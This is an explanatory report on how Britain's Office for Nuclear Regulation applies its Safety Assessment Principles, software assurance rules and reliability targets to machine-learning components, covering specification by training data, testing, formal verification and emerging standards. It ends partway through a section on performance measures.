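# Applying nuclear safety assessment principles to machine-learning components

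## How Britain judges nuclear safety, and what a learned component is

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is Britain's independent regulator of nuclear safety and security. Its inspectors judge reactors, fuel plants and waste stores against a published set of Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs), whose earliest version dates from 1979. The SAPs mostly cover equipment that engineers specify before it is built, such as pressure vessels, pumps, concrete, wiring, and computer programs written line by line. A learned component, by contrast, is the part of a machine-learning system whose behaviour came from training on data, so an inspector has no written design of that behaviour to read. Since 2021 ONR has been working with outside consultants and industry to determine how far principles meant for designed equipment apply to such components.

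### Goals, licences and safety cases

British nuclear regulation sets goals and mostly lets the operator choose how to meet them. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires anyone running a nuclear installation, with certain exceptions, to hold a site licence from ONR, which attaches conditions to it. There are 36 standard conditions, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*. A few of them matter for any computer that plays a part in safety. Condition 14 requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases. Condition 22 covers modifications to existing plant, condition 27 forbids operation without suitable safety devices and circuits in good working order, and condition 28 requires regular examination, maintenance and testing.

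The duty holder is the organisation legally responsible for safety, usually the licensee. It produces the safety case, the documented argument and evidence that a facility or activity is safe. ONR's inspectors examine the claims, arguments and evidence in a sample of these cases, and may visit the plant to check whether a case describes it accurately. The burden of persuasion lies with the duty holder, so ONR does not have to show that a component is dangerous.

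The legal standard for how safe is safe enough comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. ONR usually expresses the same duty as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". A duty holder must keep reducing risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This duty applies at every level of risk, even where the risk is already so low that ONR would not press for further reduction.

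According to ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2020), a demonstration of ALARP starts from relevant good practice, meaning established standards and methods of engineering, operation and management. Following good practice is often enough, because the people who write standards have usually already weighed cost against risk. Where standards are sparse or do not quite fit, as will usually be the case for a learned component, the duty holder has to make the cost argument itself. The safety consultancy Adelard surveyed the field for ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) and found that standards lagged behind the technology. One standard, on low-speed automated driving, left out sensors that use machine learning and required only about five tests.

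### What the principles are and how they fit together

The SAPs are guidance for inspectors, not law, except where they repeat a legal requirement. ONR warns that they are not sufficient as design standards. An inspector picks out the principles relevant to the facility and gives more weight to the overall balance of safety than to satisfying each principle separately. The Technical Assessment Guides (TAGs) each tell inspectors how to apply the SAPs to one subject. TAG 46, on computer-based safety systems, and TAG 94, on classification, are the most relevant to learned components.

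The SAPs do not rule out a learned component in advance. A duty holder may submit a safety case that departs from the SAPs, and inspectors should consider it on its merits. The duty holder has to show that it reaches equivalent outcomes, and ONR may examine it in greater depth. The SAPs also provide for equipment that has no established code. Under principle ECS.4, the duty holder should draw on the codes for similar equipment with similar safety significance. If there are no such codes, it should rely on experience, tests and analysis under ECS.5.

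ONR (2024) made the same point more generally in its policy paper on AI, stating that the regime is technology neutral and that AI is subject to the same principles as anything else. ONR expects more explanation as the weight of the safety claim increases. Where conventional measures run in parallel and can control the risk by themselves, the duty holder need only show that an AI failure could not lead to a bad outcome. An AI system with a critical function would need much more explanation.

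Each principle has a code consisting of letters for its section and a number. Eight fundamental principles, FP.1 to FP.8, come first, and because they reflect law they use "must" where the others use "should". Sections on leadership and management (MS), safety cases (SC) and siting follow. The engineering principles are the largest part and are divided into families, such as ERL for reliability claims and EHF for human factors. The remaining sections cover radiation protection, fault analysis, numerical targets, emergencies, waste, decommissioning and contaminated land.

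Two of the engineering families, ESS and ESR, are easy to confuse. The ESS principles cover safety systems, such as automatic shutdown systems, which protect the plant when a fault occurs and have no role in normal operation. The ESR principles cover the control and instrumentation of safety-related systems, which have a role in normal operation that also benefits safety, such as keeping a spent fuel pond at the right temperature. TAG 94, published as ONR's *Categorisation of safety functions and classification of structures, systems and components (SSCs)* (2025), relates this distinction to defence in depth, the practice of placing several independent barriers between a fault and a release of radioactivity. Safety-related systems generally belong to the first two of five levels, which aim to prevent problems and catch them early. Safety systems belong to the later levels, which apply once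 something has gone wrong.

The distinction matters because ONR's 2021 review relies heavily on ESS.27, the principle for software in safety systems. ESS.27 requires a two-part argument, covering how well the supplier built the software and independent checks of the finished product. ONR accepts in TAG 46, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), that the same ideas may apply to safety-related systems where no other guidance exists. An inspector therefore has some discretion over how much of ESS.27 to apply to, say, a learned tool that only advises maintenance staff.

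### Classes, and two ways of analysing faults

Under ONR's scheme, the duty holder first sorts safety functions into three categories: A for functions with a principal role in nuclear safety, B for those that make a significant contribution, and C for the rest. The duty holder then assigns each piece of equipment a class based on its part in delivering those functions. ONR links each class to a range for the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that a system fails when it is needed.

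| Class | Part played in safety | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A principal means of fulfilling a Category A function | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000) |
| 2 | A significant contribution to a Category A function, or a principal means of ensuring a Category B function | 10⁻² to 10⁻³ (1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000) |
| 3 | Any other contribution to a categorised function | 10⁻¹ to 10⁻² (1 in 10 to 1 in 100) |

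For equipment that runs continuously, the same figures are used as failures per year. Either type of system can fall in any class, so "safety-related" does not mean "less important". ONR observes, though, that control systems for normal operation are often too complex for a high class to be practicable, and that protective systems usually end up in the highest class. Complexity already limits the reliability that can be claimed for conventional software. ONR regards 10⁻⁴ as the lowest pfd that can be justified for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques, so such a system cannot claim the part of the Class 1 band below that figure.

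In deterministic analysis, the analyst assumes that a fault has happened, such as a loss of cooling, makes cautious assumptions about the state of the plant, and asks whether the protection would still cope. The answer is yes or no, with a margin. For Class 1 equipment, ONR adds the single failure criterion, under which no single random failure within the safety systems may prevent the safety function. For software, "deterministic" has a related meaning and describes evidence about how the developers built the code and what analysis of it reveals. ONR wants the case for software to rest primarily on deterministic methods, with statistical testing as possible support, because software reliability is internationally recognised as hard to quantify.

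Probabilistic safety analysis estimates how often faults occur and how likely each barrier is to fail. Suppose a fault occurs once in a hundred years and the system that guards against it fails on one demand in a thousand. The frequency of an unprotected fault is then 10⁻² × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁵ per year. An analyst repeats this for many fault sequences, adds up the results, and compares them with the numerical targets in the SAPs. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and it needs a believable figure for every component in the chain. Under principle FA.1, a duty holder should carry out both deterministic and probabilistic analysis, along with a study of severe accidents. A learned component makes both kinds of analysis difficult, because the deterministic analyst needs to know what it will do in the postulated fault and the probabilistic analyst needs its probability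 of failure on demand (pfd).

### What training produces

A learned component might sort images of welds into cracked and sound. Its developers choose a flexible mathematical function, typically a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values, and feed it images that specialists have labelled. An algorithm adjusts the values step by step so that the network's answers match the labels more closely. The developers do not write down what a crack looks like. The finished component consists of the adjusted values and the ordinary software that runs them. No single value corresponds to a requirement, so the usual method of tracing a requirement to a line of code does not work.

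Developers use three sets of data. Training data shape the component and should represent the real task, including how common each type of object is. Developers use validation data to check progress during training, and often draw them from the same pool as the training data. Test data must be completely independent, because developers use them to assess performance on cases that had no part in the training. The test set may deliberately have a different mix, such as more of the rare defects that matter most.

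The term "validation" can mislead readers who come from nuclear software. ONR uses it to mean testing the whole integrated computer system against its functional, performance and interface requirements. In machine learning, a good score on validation data is much weaker evidence, because the developers used the same data while tuning the component.

Components also differ in when they stop learning. A pre-trained component learns before deployment and then stays fixed. A continuously learning component keeps adjusting to the data it receives in service. This helps it adapt to new surroundings, but its behaviour can drift into something unsafe, and its safety case may no longer describe it accurately. ONR's 2021 review assumes pre-trained systems unless it states otherwise. Developers will probably have to update even these, and any change to the model or its training data means repeating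 most of the testing.

Realistic nuclear uses are mostly modest ones:

- **Inspection images.** A classifier goes through pictures from a pipe-inspection robot and marks possible defects for a specialist. A missed crack weakens prevention, the first level of defence.
- **Leak detection.** A component learns the normal pattern of readings from level or density sensors and flags departures from it. It needs no labelled examples of leaks. ONR lists leak detection among the functions that may be necessary to control the temperature of a spent fuel pond, so a learned detector there could well be safety-related.
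- **Predictive maintenance.** A component estimates from plant data when a pump or valve is close to failing, and the operator schedules work accordingly.
- **Robots.** Machines with learned perception can enter places where radiation keeps people out. A British research programme, Robotics and Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear, carried out the first autonomous radiation survey of a former alpha laboratory at Sellafield, the large reprocessing and waste site in north-west England.

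None of these shuts down a reactor. ONR said in April 2024 that nobody had yet used AI for a critical safety or security function in the civil nuclear sector, although it was already regulating some early uses.

### The finding of 2021 and the three questions behind it

Adelard's brief was to advise whether existing regulation suited AI and machine learning. In ONR's 2021 review, it concluded that the principles are strong, but that the guidance beneath them needs interpretation, and some additional rationale, before anyone can apply it meaningfully to a learned component. ONR later summarised this as a finding that its approach was "fundamentally sound". That summary is fair, if a little too reassuring. The reviewers read the SAPs and TAGs clause by clause, but no learned component then had a critical job in a British civil plant, so the principles had not yet been tested on a hard case.

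The reviewers singled out three of the eight fundamental principles.

FP.1 places the prime responsibility for safety on the person or organisation responsible for the facility, and the licensee cannot delegate it. The reviewers asked whether relying on AI would undermine that responsibility, and how to treat delegating authority to a system that acts by itself. The legal position seems clear enough, since a machine cannot be a duty holder. In practice, however, a licensee may be answerable for decisions that its staff had no real opportunity to check.

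Under FP.3, protection must provide the highest level of safety that is reasonably practicable. If a learned component, such as an AI adviser, helped control-room operators make fewer mistakes at a reasonable cost, the ALARP duty would be a reason to install it. But someone would have to show that it helps, and the reviewers asked how to demonstrate its reliability.

FP.4 looks like the hardest of the three. Duty holders must "demonstrate effective understanding and control of the hazards" through systematic safety assessment. It is unclear what it means to understand a component when even its developers cannot explain its decisions step by step. The reviewers also asked how anyone could systematically assess technology that is complex, adaptable and hard to predict. How difficult FP.4 is to meet depends largely on whether "understanding" must cover the component's internal workings or whether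 it is enough to know its limits and the consequences of its failure, which the SAPs do not specify.

### From 2021 to the end of 2026

ONR's work on AI since the review has gone roughly as follows.

- **June 2021:** Adelard completes its review.
- **2023:** ONR and the Environment Agency pilot a regulatory sandbox, an exercise in which regulators and industry examine a proposed application before anyone seeks permission to use it. They publish the outcome in November.
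- **April 2024:** ONR issues its policy paper, starts a second phase of research and promises to update its guidance as the use of AI matures. A joint paper with the American and Canadian regulators is in preparation.
- **March 2026:** Adelard completes two further reports for ONR, one on the safety characteristics of AI technologies and one setting out a route map. Both treat the learned component as part of an "AI-modulated system" that also includes people, data, equipment and training.
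- **By June 2026:** ONR publishes the report of a second sandbox, with a notice on the same page as ONR's *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment*.

The promised guidance has been slower to come than the research. ONR made no technical changes to TAG 46 when it issued the current version in December 2023, and the next major review is due in December 2026. The SAPs are closer to revision. ONR (2025) began reviewing them in September 2025 and planned to publish in summer 2026, but it later opened a consultation from 27 July to 18 September and moved the final version to December (ONR, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). At the start of December, the 2020 text still appears to be in use. ONR says it wants a shorter document with succinct, goal-setting principles, and it used AI, under human oversight, to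 help draft it. ONR is also open to a further revision for matters not ready in time, so any new text on learned components might come even later.

A separate reform is relevant to ALARP. In November 2025 a government taskforce led by John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, published 47 recommendations for nuclear regulation. Its central finding, according to ONR in Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), was that the framework had come to require more process than the risks warranted. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026 and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, subject to legislation.

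So far the reform has changed how people apply ALARP more than it has changed the duty itself. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK reforms nuclear regulation* describes a document, agreed between government, regulators and industry, that sets out nine principles for applying ALARP. ONR revised its guidance on safety cases in June 2026 to make them clearer and more proportionate. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that ONR has also published a policy on relevant good practice. The policy emphasises that good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe, and that inspectors may draw on wider industry and international sources for it. That could help a duty holder with a learned component, because nuclear-specific standards for such components are scarce. The clarified definitions of risk had still not appeared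 at the end of September, when Wangmo reported that they were more than 90 days late. Until they appear, a duty holder preparing a case for a learned component must still meet the old legal test, with only a general signal that ONR wants the argument to be proportionate to the risk.

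## The two-part argument for software, and where it breaks down

ONR asks for the two-part argument in ESS.27 because computer-based systems are usually too complex for traditional reliability assessment. An engineer can estimate a relay's failure rate from the records of thousands of similar relays, but each program is a new design with its own mistakes, so no such records exist for it. The duty holder therefore relies on two kinds of evidence. Production excellence concerns how well the suppliers specified, built and tested the software. Independent confidence-building measures are checks of the finished system by people who did not build it.

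The approach developed during the licensing of Sizewell B, the pressurised water reactor in Suffolk that began generating in 1995. Software runs its primary protection system, which shuts the reactor down. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, assessed that software through a "special case procedure", which combined evidence of good production with independent analysis and testing of the code. ONR has since extended the approach to chips that engineers configure with a hardware description language, because their complexity and design process resemble those of software. A learned component also runs as software, but its design process is much less like programming.

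A duty holder that cannot complete the argument can claim very little reliability for its system. In TAG 46, ONR generally limits the claim for a computer-based system to a pfd of about 3 × 10⁻¹, or three failures in ten demands, unless a robust justification supports a better figure. Duty holders provide that justification through ESS.27.

### What each part requires

Production excellence runs from the first specification to commissioning on site. ONR expects the suppliers to follow current standards for safety software, to work under a modern quality management system and to test every system function. People who had no part in the specification or design should check each phase and validate the whole system before it goes to site. Once it is installed, people who had no part in its specification, design or manufacture should devise a demonstration that it works with the plant.

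If the assessment finds a weakness in how the software was produced, the duty holder should compensate with work aimed at that weakness. For example, if a supplier kept poor records of its code reviews, the duty holder might run a static analysis tool, which examines code without executing it. The duty holder could not also count that analysis as an independent check, but could use a different tool for one.

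Independent confidence-building normally starts after the supplier has finished its own verification and any compensating work. A separate team examines the software, the production process and the test programme, using different methods from the supplier's where reasonably practicable. For Class 1 systems, ONR also wants someone to work backwards from the machine code and compare it with the specification, to check for errors or unwanted code.

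Strength in one part can reduce what ONR expects of the other, but both have to be sound. If the independent checks reveal a significant number of faults, the duty holder must not only fix them but also re-examine the production process to establish that similar errors have not arisen elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks. This is sensible when faults are unexpected, but the developers of a component that reads weld images know from the start that it will get some test images wrong. Read literally, the rule would send every such component back to production indefinitely.

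### Three readings and no stated rationale

It is less clear how the two parts combine. The reviewers who wrote ONR's 2021 review found three possible readings:

- Each part shows by itself that the software is fit for purpose. Confidence grows because the two assessments differ and are less likely to miss the same things.
- Production excellence shows that the software is fit for purpose. The independent team then concentrates on the places where the case looks weak, and its assessment is only partial.
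- Production excellence shows that the process and its documents were excellent. The independent assessment has to show that the software is fit for purpose.

ONR's wording gives some support to each. The SAPs call for a thorough independent assessment of fitness for purpose, which suggests that this part of the argument could stand alone. The reviewers thought it did not seem to work that way in practice, especially for Classes 2 and 3. They also asked whether a process can count as excellent if its product is poor. They noted that the definition does not require the tests to succeed, though they admitted this point was pedantic.

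This ambiguity probably matters little with conventional software, because a good supplier can satisfy all three readings. With a learned component, the choice of reading could decide whether a safety case is possible. If production excellence has to establish fitness for purpose, the duty holder needs settled good practice for training models, and there is little of it. If the independent assessment has to establish it, the duty holder depends mostly on testing a finished model whose internal structure gives little indication of where to look for faults. If each part must suffice alone, the duty holder has both problems.

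The reviewers' more serious complaint was that ONR gives no rationale for the two parts. They could not tell whether independence is meant to guard against errors in shared tools, a team's fixed way of thinking, organisational failure, weaknesses in the underlying theory, or all of these. The SAPs also do not tie ESS.27 to a higher principle, such as FP.3 on optimising protection, that an inspector could appeal to when the detailed requirements do not fit.

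The standards behind ESS.27 have the same gap. Their recommendations presumably draw on experience of assessing earlier systems, but the standards do not record how that experience supports each one. A technique may also be good policy on average without helping in a given case. Diverse software development, for example, can be shown to increase reliability on average, but whether it has improved a specific system needs separate evaluation. Without the original reasons, it is hard to judge whether a new technique for neural networks does the same job as an old one for code. The reviewers proposed modelling the three readings under different assumptions about errors and checks, to see when each leads to better regulatory decisions.

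### Data in place of a specification

ONR expects unambiguous, comprehensive and verified specifications from the earliest stages of production. For Class 1 systems, it also expects developers to execute the specification where practicable, so that all professionals involved can observe the behaviour it describes.

It is usually impossible to write such a document for a learned component. According to Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), people tend to use AI for tasks that need human judgement, where the correct answer for each input may be subjective or unknown. The written requirement is high-level, such as "identify people in an image". The training data determine the rest, so they act as the real specification.

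What this means depends on how the component learns:

- In supervised learning, the specification consists of examples with the correct answers attached.
- In reinforcement learning, the developers write a reward function, a formula that scores the component's actions, and training searches for behaviour that scores well. The developers then have to show that the best-scoring behaviour also meets every safety requirement.
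- In unsupervised learning, which suits leak detection and some predictive maintenance, the data carry no answers at all. An independent checker has very little to compare the output with.

An independent team should check whether the specification is adequate and whether the designers interpreted it properly. With conventional software, the team can read the requirements and look for contradictions and omissions, but with a trained weld classifier it would have to infer the rule from a large collection of labelled images. Two specialists may have used different criteria to distinguish scratches from cracks, and no document would record the disagreement.

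Adelard proposes specifying performance over a stated range of inputs. A requirement to detect every crack is useless because the component will certainly fail it. A workable requirement would state the range of images, set stricter detection rates for larger cracks or more important structures, and allow more false alarms than missed defects. Such a requirement is testable, but it is weaker because it allows a proportion of failures without identifying which cases will fail.

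### Tracing a fault and removing it

The usual case for safety software rests on a chain of design documents. Requirements lead to a system design, then to modules and code, and engineers test the result at each level against the document it was based on. According to Adelard, this approach assumes that reviewers can see the design and understand how its choices affect behaviour, that analysis and testing can find the faults, and that engineers can then remove or mitigate them.

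Training breaks this chain because a single weight (a value in the network that training adjusts) may contribute to recognising cracks, shadows and paint marks. Adelard doubts whether "fault" is the right word for a trained model. A fault in a program is a design defect that somebody could locate, but a trained model may produce only an unwanted output, which Adelard calls an error.

Machine-learning components are also harder to repair than conventional software. Suppose a conventional program raises an alarm when a temperature goes above 60°C, but should also raise it at exactly 60°C. A programmer changes one comparison, identifies the functions that use the result, and retests them. If a weld classifier misses cracks near the edge of an image, its developers add more examples of such cracks and retrain it. Retraining can change every weight, and the new version may miss cracks in the middle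 that the old one found. Adelard notes that even changing the order of the training data can significantly alter the resulting model. It considers it infeasible at present to predict the effect of a modification on any but the simplest models.

Machine learning weakens the argument from production excellence, even for a developer that follows every available standard. In conventional development, each phase gives engineers a chance to find and remove mistakes made in earlier phases, but training offers few such chances. Developers can discard a bad model and train another, but they cannot inspect the first one, locate the mistake and show that they have removed it.

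Many developers start with a model trained by another company and adapt it with a smaller set of their own data. This makes production excellence harder to demonstrate, because ONR expects the evidence to cover a commercial product's development before it went on sale, which requires the manufacturer's cooperation. For many pre-trained models, the origin of the code or the training data is unknown, so a duty holder could fully document its own adaptation but be unable to show how most of the model's behaviour arose.

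Some of the old argument still holds. A learned component needs conventional software to prepare its inputs, run its calculations and pass on the results, and all the usual methods apply to that software and are worth using. The 2021 reviewers cite a robotics system in which an invalid numerical value could cause uncontrolled acceleration. Static analysis can prove that the code running a model is free from run-time errors such as numerical overflow. Developers can also strictly control the data, algorithm, training process and final weights so that others can reproduce the model. This is good evidence of disciplined development, but it does not show that the model learned the right thing.

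### Testing every function

A small neural network would satisfy many of ONR's rules for safe code quite easily. TAG 46 discourages interrupts, recursion and loops without a fixed limit, and calls for safety programs to run in a fixed sequence. A simple network is mostly multiplication and addition in a fixed order.

Applying the rules for code to a neural network does not get the duty holder far, because the network's behaviour depends mainly on its learned weights. ONR expects tests to execute every line of a program, every branch for Class 1 and Class 2 safety systems, and every path for Class 1. Processing one image might execute almost every line of a simple network's code and give hardly any information about how the network will treat the next image. Full line coverage is therefore close to meaningless here, though it is real evidence for a conventional program.

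Testers of conventional software can also concentrate on boundaries. They can test the temperature alarm just below, at and just above 60°C, because they know from reading the code that nothing odd happens at 43°C. Adelard points out that this depends on identifying the boundaries and on predictable behaviour between them. A trained image classifier may have no boundary that anyone can describe, and researchers have observed errors far from where they expected them. Automation offers limited help because a person usually has to label each test image or judge each answer.

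The independent team faces the same problem when it attempts the "searching analysis" of the final product that the SAPs call for. The 2021 reviewers listed static analysis, model checking and simulation as possible tools, but left open whether these would be adequate. Methods invented specially for neural networks are best suited to learned components, but they also face the heaviest burden of proof. Under TAG 46, the duty holder must show that a technique is adequate before applying it, and new and unproven techniques need especially comprehensive demonstrations. ONR is right to ask for this, because an unreliable checking tool gives false confidence.

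### Systematic failures that look random

Engineers usually distinguish random failures from systematic ones. The failure of a worn pump bearing is random. Nobody can predict when it will happen, although records of similar pumps show how often it does. A software fault is systematic, because the same input in the same state produces the same failure every time, and every copy of the program contains the fault.

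A pre-trained component is systematic in this sense too, because it will normally return the same answer when given the same image. But engineers cannot describe the images it gets wrong with a rule such as "it fails when the crack is within ten pixels of the edge", because the real condition may be a complicated function of thousands of pixel values. Adelard concludes that it is more practical to treat the failures as random and describe them by a rate.

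This is a reasonable choice, but the word "random" can mislead. If two pumps each fail on one demand in a hundred and their failures are independent, both fail together on about one demand in 10,000. If a classifier misses one crack in a hundred, running a second copy on the same images leaves the combined miss rate at one in a hundred, because both copies miss the same cracks. The rate also applies only to a particular mix of images. If the share of difficult images grows, the rate rises even though the classifier has not changed.

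Established methods for random failures do not transfer easily either. In a fault tree, for example, the analyst starts with a system failure and traces it back to combinations of failed parts. A trained model cannot be broken down this way. The analyst can include the whole model as one box with a failure rate, but cannot calculate that rate from the reliability of its neurons.

ONR prefers deterministic evidence. According to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, safety arguments have traditionally relied on proving that a system operates deterministically and safely across all its functions. The safety case for a learned component has to rely much more on statistical evidence, because an analyst can show so little by examining the component's design.

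An inspector might object that this abandons the deterministic approach where it matters most. The 2021 reviewers partly answered this by arguing that deterministic analysis also contains uncertain judgements, which a probabilistic framework can make explicit if it can handle ignorance as well as chance. That is a fair point about conventional software, where engineers can easily mistake a tidy argument for certainty. But it does not make up for the missing design evidence, because a measured failure rate only describes what happened on a sample of inputs, while a good design argument also gives a reason to expect the same on other inputs.

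### How far formal verification helps

Adelard concluded in 2026 that the difficulty of defining the expected behaviour, combined with the limits of testing, is "effectively insurmountable" with current technology for all but the simplest applications. A learned component therefore cannot at present achieve the same reliability as conventional software, whether measured by failures on demand or failures per year. This does not rule out its use, since the rest of the system may tolerate its failures and the benefits may outweigh the risks. But the duty holder should not expect to treat it as conventional software with some additional documentation.

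Formal verification is the best reason to doubt this conclusion. It produces a mathematical proof about how a trained network behaves on every input in a defined region, including untested inputs. If it worked generally, it would provide the deterministic evidence that seems to be missing.

A verification tool takes a network *f*, a region of inputs *X* and a property *P*, and tries to prove that *P* holds for *f(x)* for every *x* in *X*, usually by searching for a counterexample. In a common type of network, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive (the neuron is "on") or zero if it is not ("off"). Once the tool fixes which neurons are on and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But *n* neurons allow up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

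Tools avoid checking most of these patterns by calculating bounds. Suppose that a neuron computes 2*a* − *b*, where *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 1. The result must lie between −1 and 2. This is enough to prove a property that requires a result below 3, but a property that requires a result below 1.5 needs a more detailed analysis. The earlier layers may always make *a* and *b* equal, in which case the true maximum is 1 and the property holds. In a large network, this looseness in the bounds accumulates from layer to layer, and the tool may run out of time without proving or disproving the property.

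In a well-known success from 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues applied their tool Reluplex to an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system used 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five numerical inputs such as distance and heading. The researchers proved for most of the networks that, within stated ranges, the network would not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. They also found a counterexample to another desirable property. They proved that checking networks of this kind is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially in the worst case.

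Tools have improved a great deal since then. Researchers have compared them in an annual competition since 2020, and the leading ones can verify some properties of image classifiers with millions of weights. For these larger networks, the property is mostly local robustness. The tool proves that the network's answer for one image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount, often one or two levels of brightness out of 255. This proof is useful against some kinds of noise and interference, but it does not show that the original answer was correct, and it does not apply to a different photograph of the same weld.

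Faster tools alone will not solve this, because a proof needs a stated property. To prove that a classifier flags every crack longer than 5 mm, someone would have to define mathematically the set of all images containing such a crack. An engineer who could do that would already have much of the specification whose absence caused the problem. Formal verification can therefore replace much of the testing only when the desired behaviour is easy to express.

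So Adelard's conclusion seems right for cameras and other data-rich sensors, but less certain for small networks with a few numerical inputs. One of its supporting arguments is that if engineers could determine the correct output for every input, they could probably build the function without AI. The collision-avoidance networks are a partial counterexample. They approximated an existing table of scores, reducing the storage needed from more than two gigabytes to a few megabytes. A nuclear equivalent might be a network that imitates a slow physics program to estimate the temperature of a fuel pond. Its developers could compare it with the original program and perhaps prove that its output stays within physical limits or always rises when the heat load rises.

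Even then, a proof establishes only the stated property and does not give a probability of failure on demand. It applies only if the real inputs stay in the region the tool examined. It may also assume exact arithmetic, whereas a computer rounds its results. ONR prefers fixed-point arithmetic in safety software unless floating point contributes to safety, but neural networks commonly use floating point. A convincing case would have to cover the arithmetic that runs on the plant and the correctness of the verification tool.

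### Standards that might define good practice

Production excellence depends on accepted standards, so a good standard for learned components would solve part of the problem. For conventional software in nuclear power plants, ONR points to IEC 60880 for Category A functions and IEC 62138 for Categories B and C. It also uses IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, which grades its techniques by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. As a starting point, ONR expects SIL 4 techniques for Class 1, SIL 2 for Class 2 and SIL 1 for Class 3.

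These lists do not fit learned components well. IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, although this is narrower than using a trained model to perform a function. The IET finds that the methods for building AI differ so much from those in conventional safety standards that developers will need alternative safety arguments. It still expects them to make all reasonable efforts to meet the principles of the existing standards by other means.

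Several newer documents could help:

- **ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024)** is the closest match in subject. It covers the use of AI inside safety functions, and the use of conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls. It follows the terminology of IEC 61508 and separates AI technology to which existing standards can apply from technology that needs other methods. As a technical report, it gives guidance and sets no requirements. Its intended successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the guidance into requirements.
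- **ISO/PAS 8800 (2024)** applies to road vehicles. It deals with outputs that are not good enough for the task, as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors. This is a helpful distinction for a learned component, which can run exactly as its developers built it and still give an inadequate answer. It also describes safety-related properties around which a developer can build an argument.
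- **UL 4600** is an American standard for autonomous products and covers their whole life cycle. The 2021 reviewers liked its lists of pitfalls, which an assessor could use to look for holes in a safety case. They found that it repeated much of what existing safety standards contain and, on an initial look, relied on IEC 61508 and its automotive counterpart for development.
- **IEC TR 63468 (2023)** concerns AI in nuclear instrumentation and control. It too is a technical report, so a supplier cannot demonstrate compliance with it in the way that it can with IEC 60880.

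None of these yet does for training what IEC 60880 does for programming. A duty holder could use them to organise its work and show that it has considered known problems. But presenting compliance with any of them as proof of production excellence would be risky, because there is little experience to show how much compliance improves reliability. Adelard also warns that a definition of good practice may go out of date very quickly as development methods change.

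Waiting for a better standard is therefore a poor plan. The 2021 reviewers recommended that ONR work with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the IEC, partly so that new standards include their rationale. This may be their most valuable suggestion on standards, because later engineers who know what each technique is for can replace one that no longer fits.

### Arguing from properties

The reviewers also suggested considering a more radical change, which was to replace the two-part argument with one based on properties of the system. A technique-based case for a weld classifier might list code review, static analysis and coverage testing, and claim that these justify a certain level of reliability. A property-based case would start with the requirements that the classifier return an answer within a fixed time, reject images outside its operating domain, and miss no more than a stated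 proportion of cracks above a given size.

The duty holder then has to provide evidence for each property and explain why the evidence is sufficient. Timing tests measure response time directly. Static analysis is less direct, because finding no overflow in the code rules out one possible cause of failure but gives no detection rate. The reviewers wanted duty holders to state exactly what each technique demonstrates and then give a theory that connects this result to the claim about the whole system. They cited work by Zhao and colleagues that does something similar, using a Bayesian method to combine evidence such as formal verification of robustness with records of successful operation.

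This has a clear advantage for new technology, because the duty holder can use whatever method supports the property and does not have to treat training as a kind of programming. It also makes gaps visible. A list of twenty completed techniques may look impressive even if none of them addresses cracks near the edge of an image, but it is hard to overlook a specific claim about those cracks that has no evidence beside it.

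The main difficulty is that the theories are often missing. The reviewers acknowledged gaps in the theory and the evidence, for conventional software as well as for AI. A property-based case can also omit a property that turns out to matter. Production excellence is worth keeping because careful development and review give some protection by uncovering problems that nobody thought to list, even though it proves less for a trained model than for a program.

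Adelard was more cautious in 2026. It still expected an AI-modulated system, including its learned component, to follow the two-part approach. It recommended further research to develop principles for assuring AI, turn them into claims, and find out where suppliers cannot produce enough evidence. Until that work is done, the most defensible course is probably for the duty holder to apply the two-part argument in full to the conventional software, present disciplined data handling and training as limited evidence of production excellence, and make separate claims about the trained model's properties. An inspector could then reject a claim about missed cracks without having to decide whether the whole development process was excellent.

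## How much reliability can be demonstrated

A claim that a weld classifier misses no more than one crack in a hundred is only as credible as the evidence for that figure. Under principle ERL.1, ONR expects a reliability claim to take account of the equipment's novelty, experience relevant to its proposed environment, and uncertainties in operating conditions, physical data and design methods. Under ERL.2, the duty holder should state how it will achieve the claimed reliability in practice and support this with an analysis of random and systematic failures. Under ERL.4, it should include a margin of conservatism when it relies on a safety-related system to make a fault sequence less frequent.

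A learned component does badly on almost everything in ERL.1. It is novel, it has little or no nuclear operating experience, and its developers cannot predict the effects of their design choices. Where equipment has no reliability data, the SAPs allow the duty holder to argue case by case from the technical issues, from precedents in comparable circumstances and, for complex items, from an independent assessment. In practice, a reliability figure for a learned component has to come from tests, from judgement formed before the tests, or from both.

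### Accuracy, precision and recall

The simplest performance figure that machine-learning developers publish is accuracy, the share of inputs that the component gets right. Accuracy is a poor guide when the important cases are rare. If 100 out of 10,000 weld images show a crack, a program that always answers "no crack" is 99% accurate but finds no cracks. A real classifier might find 90 of the cracks and raise false alarms on 180 sound welds. It would be far more useful, but its accuracy would be lower, at 98.1%.

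ONR's 2021 review recommends measures that separate the two kinds of error:

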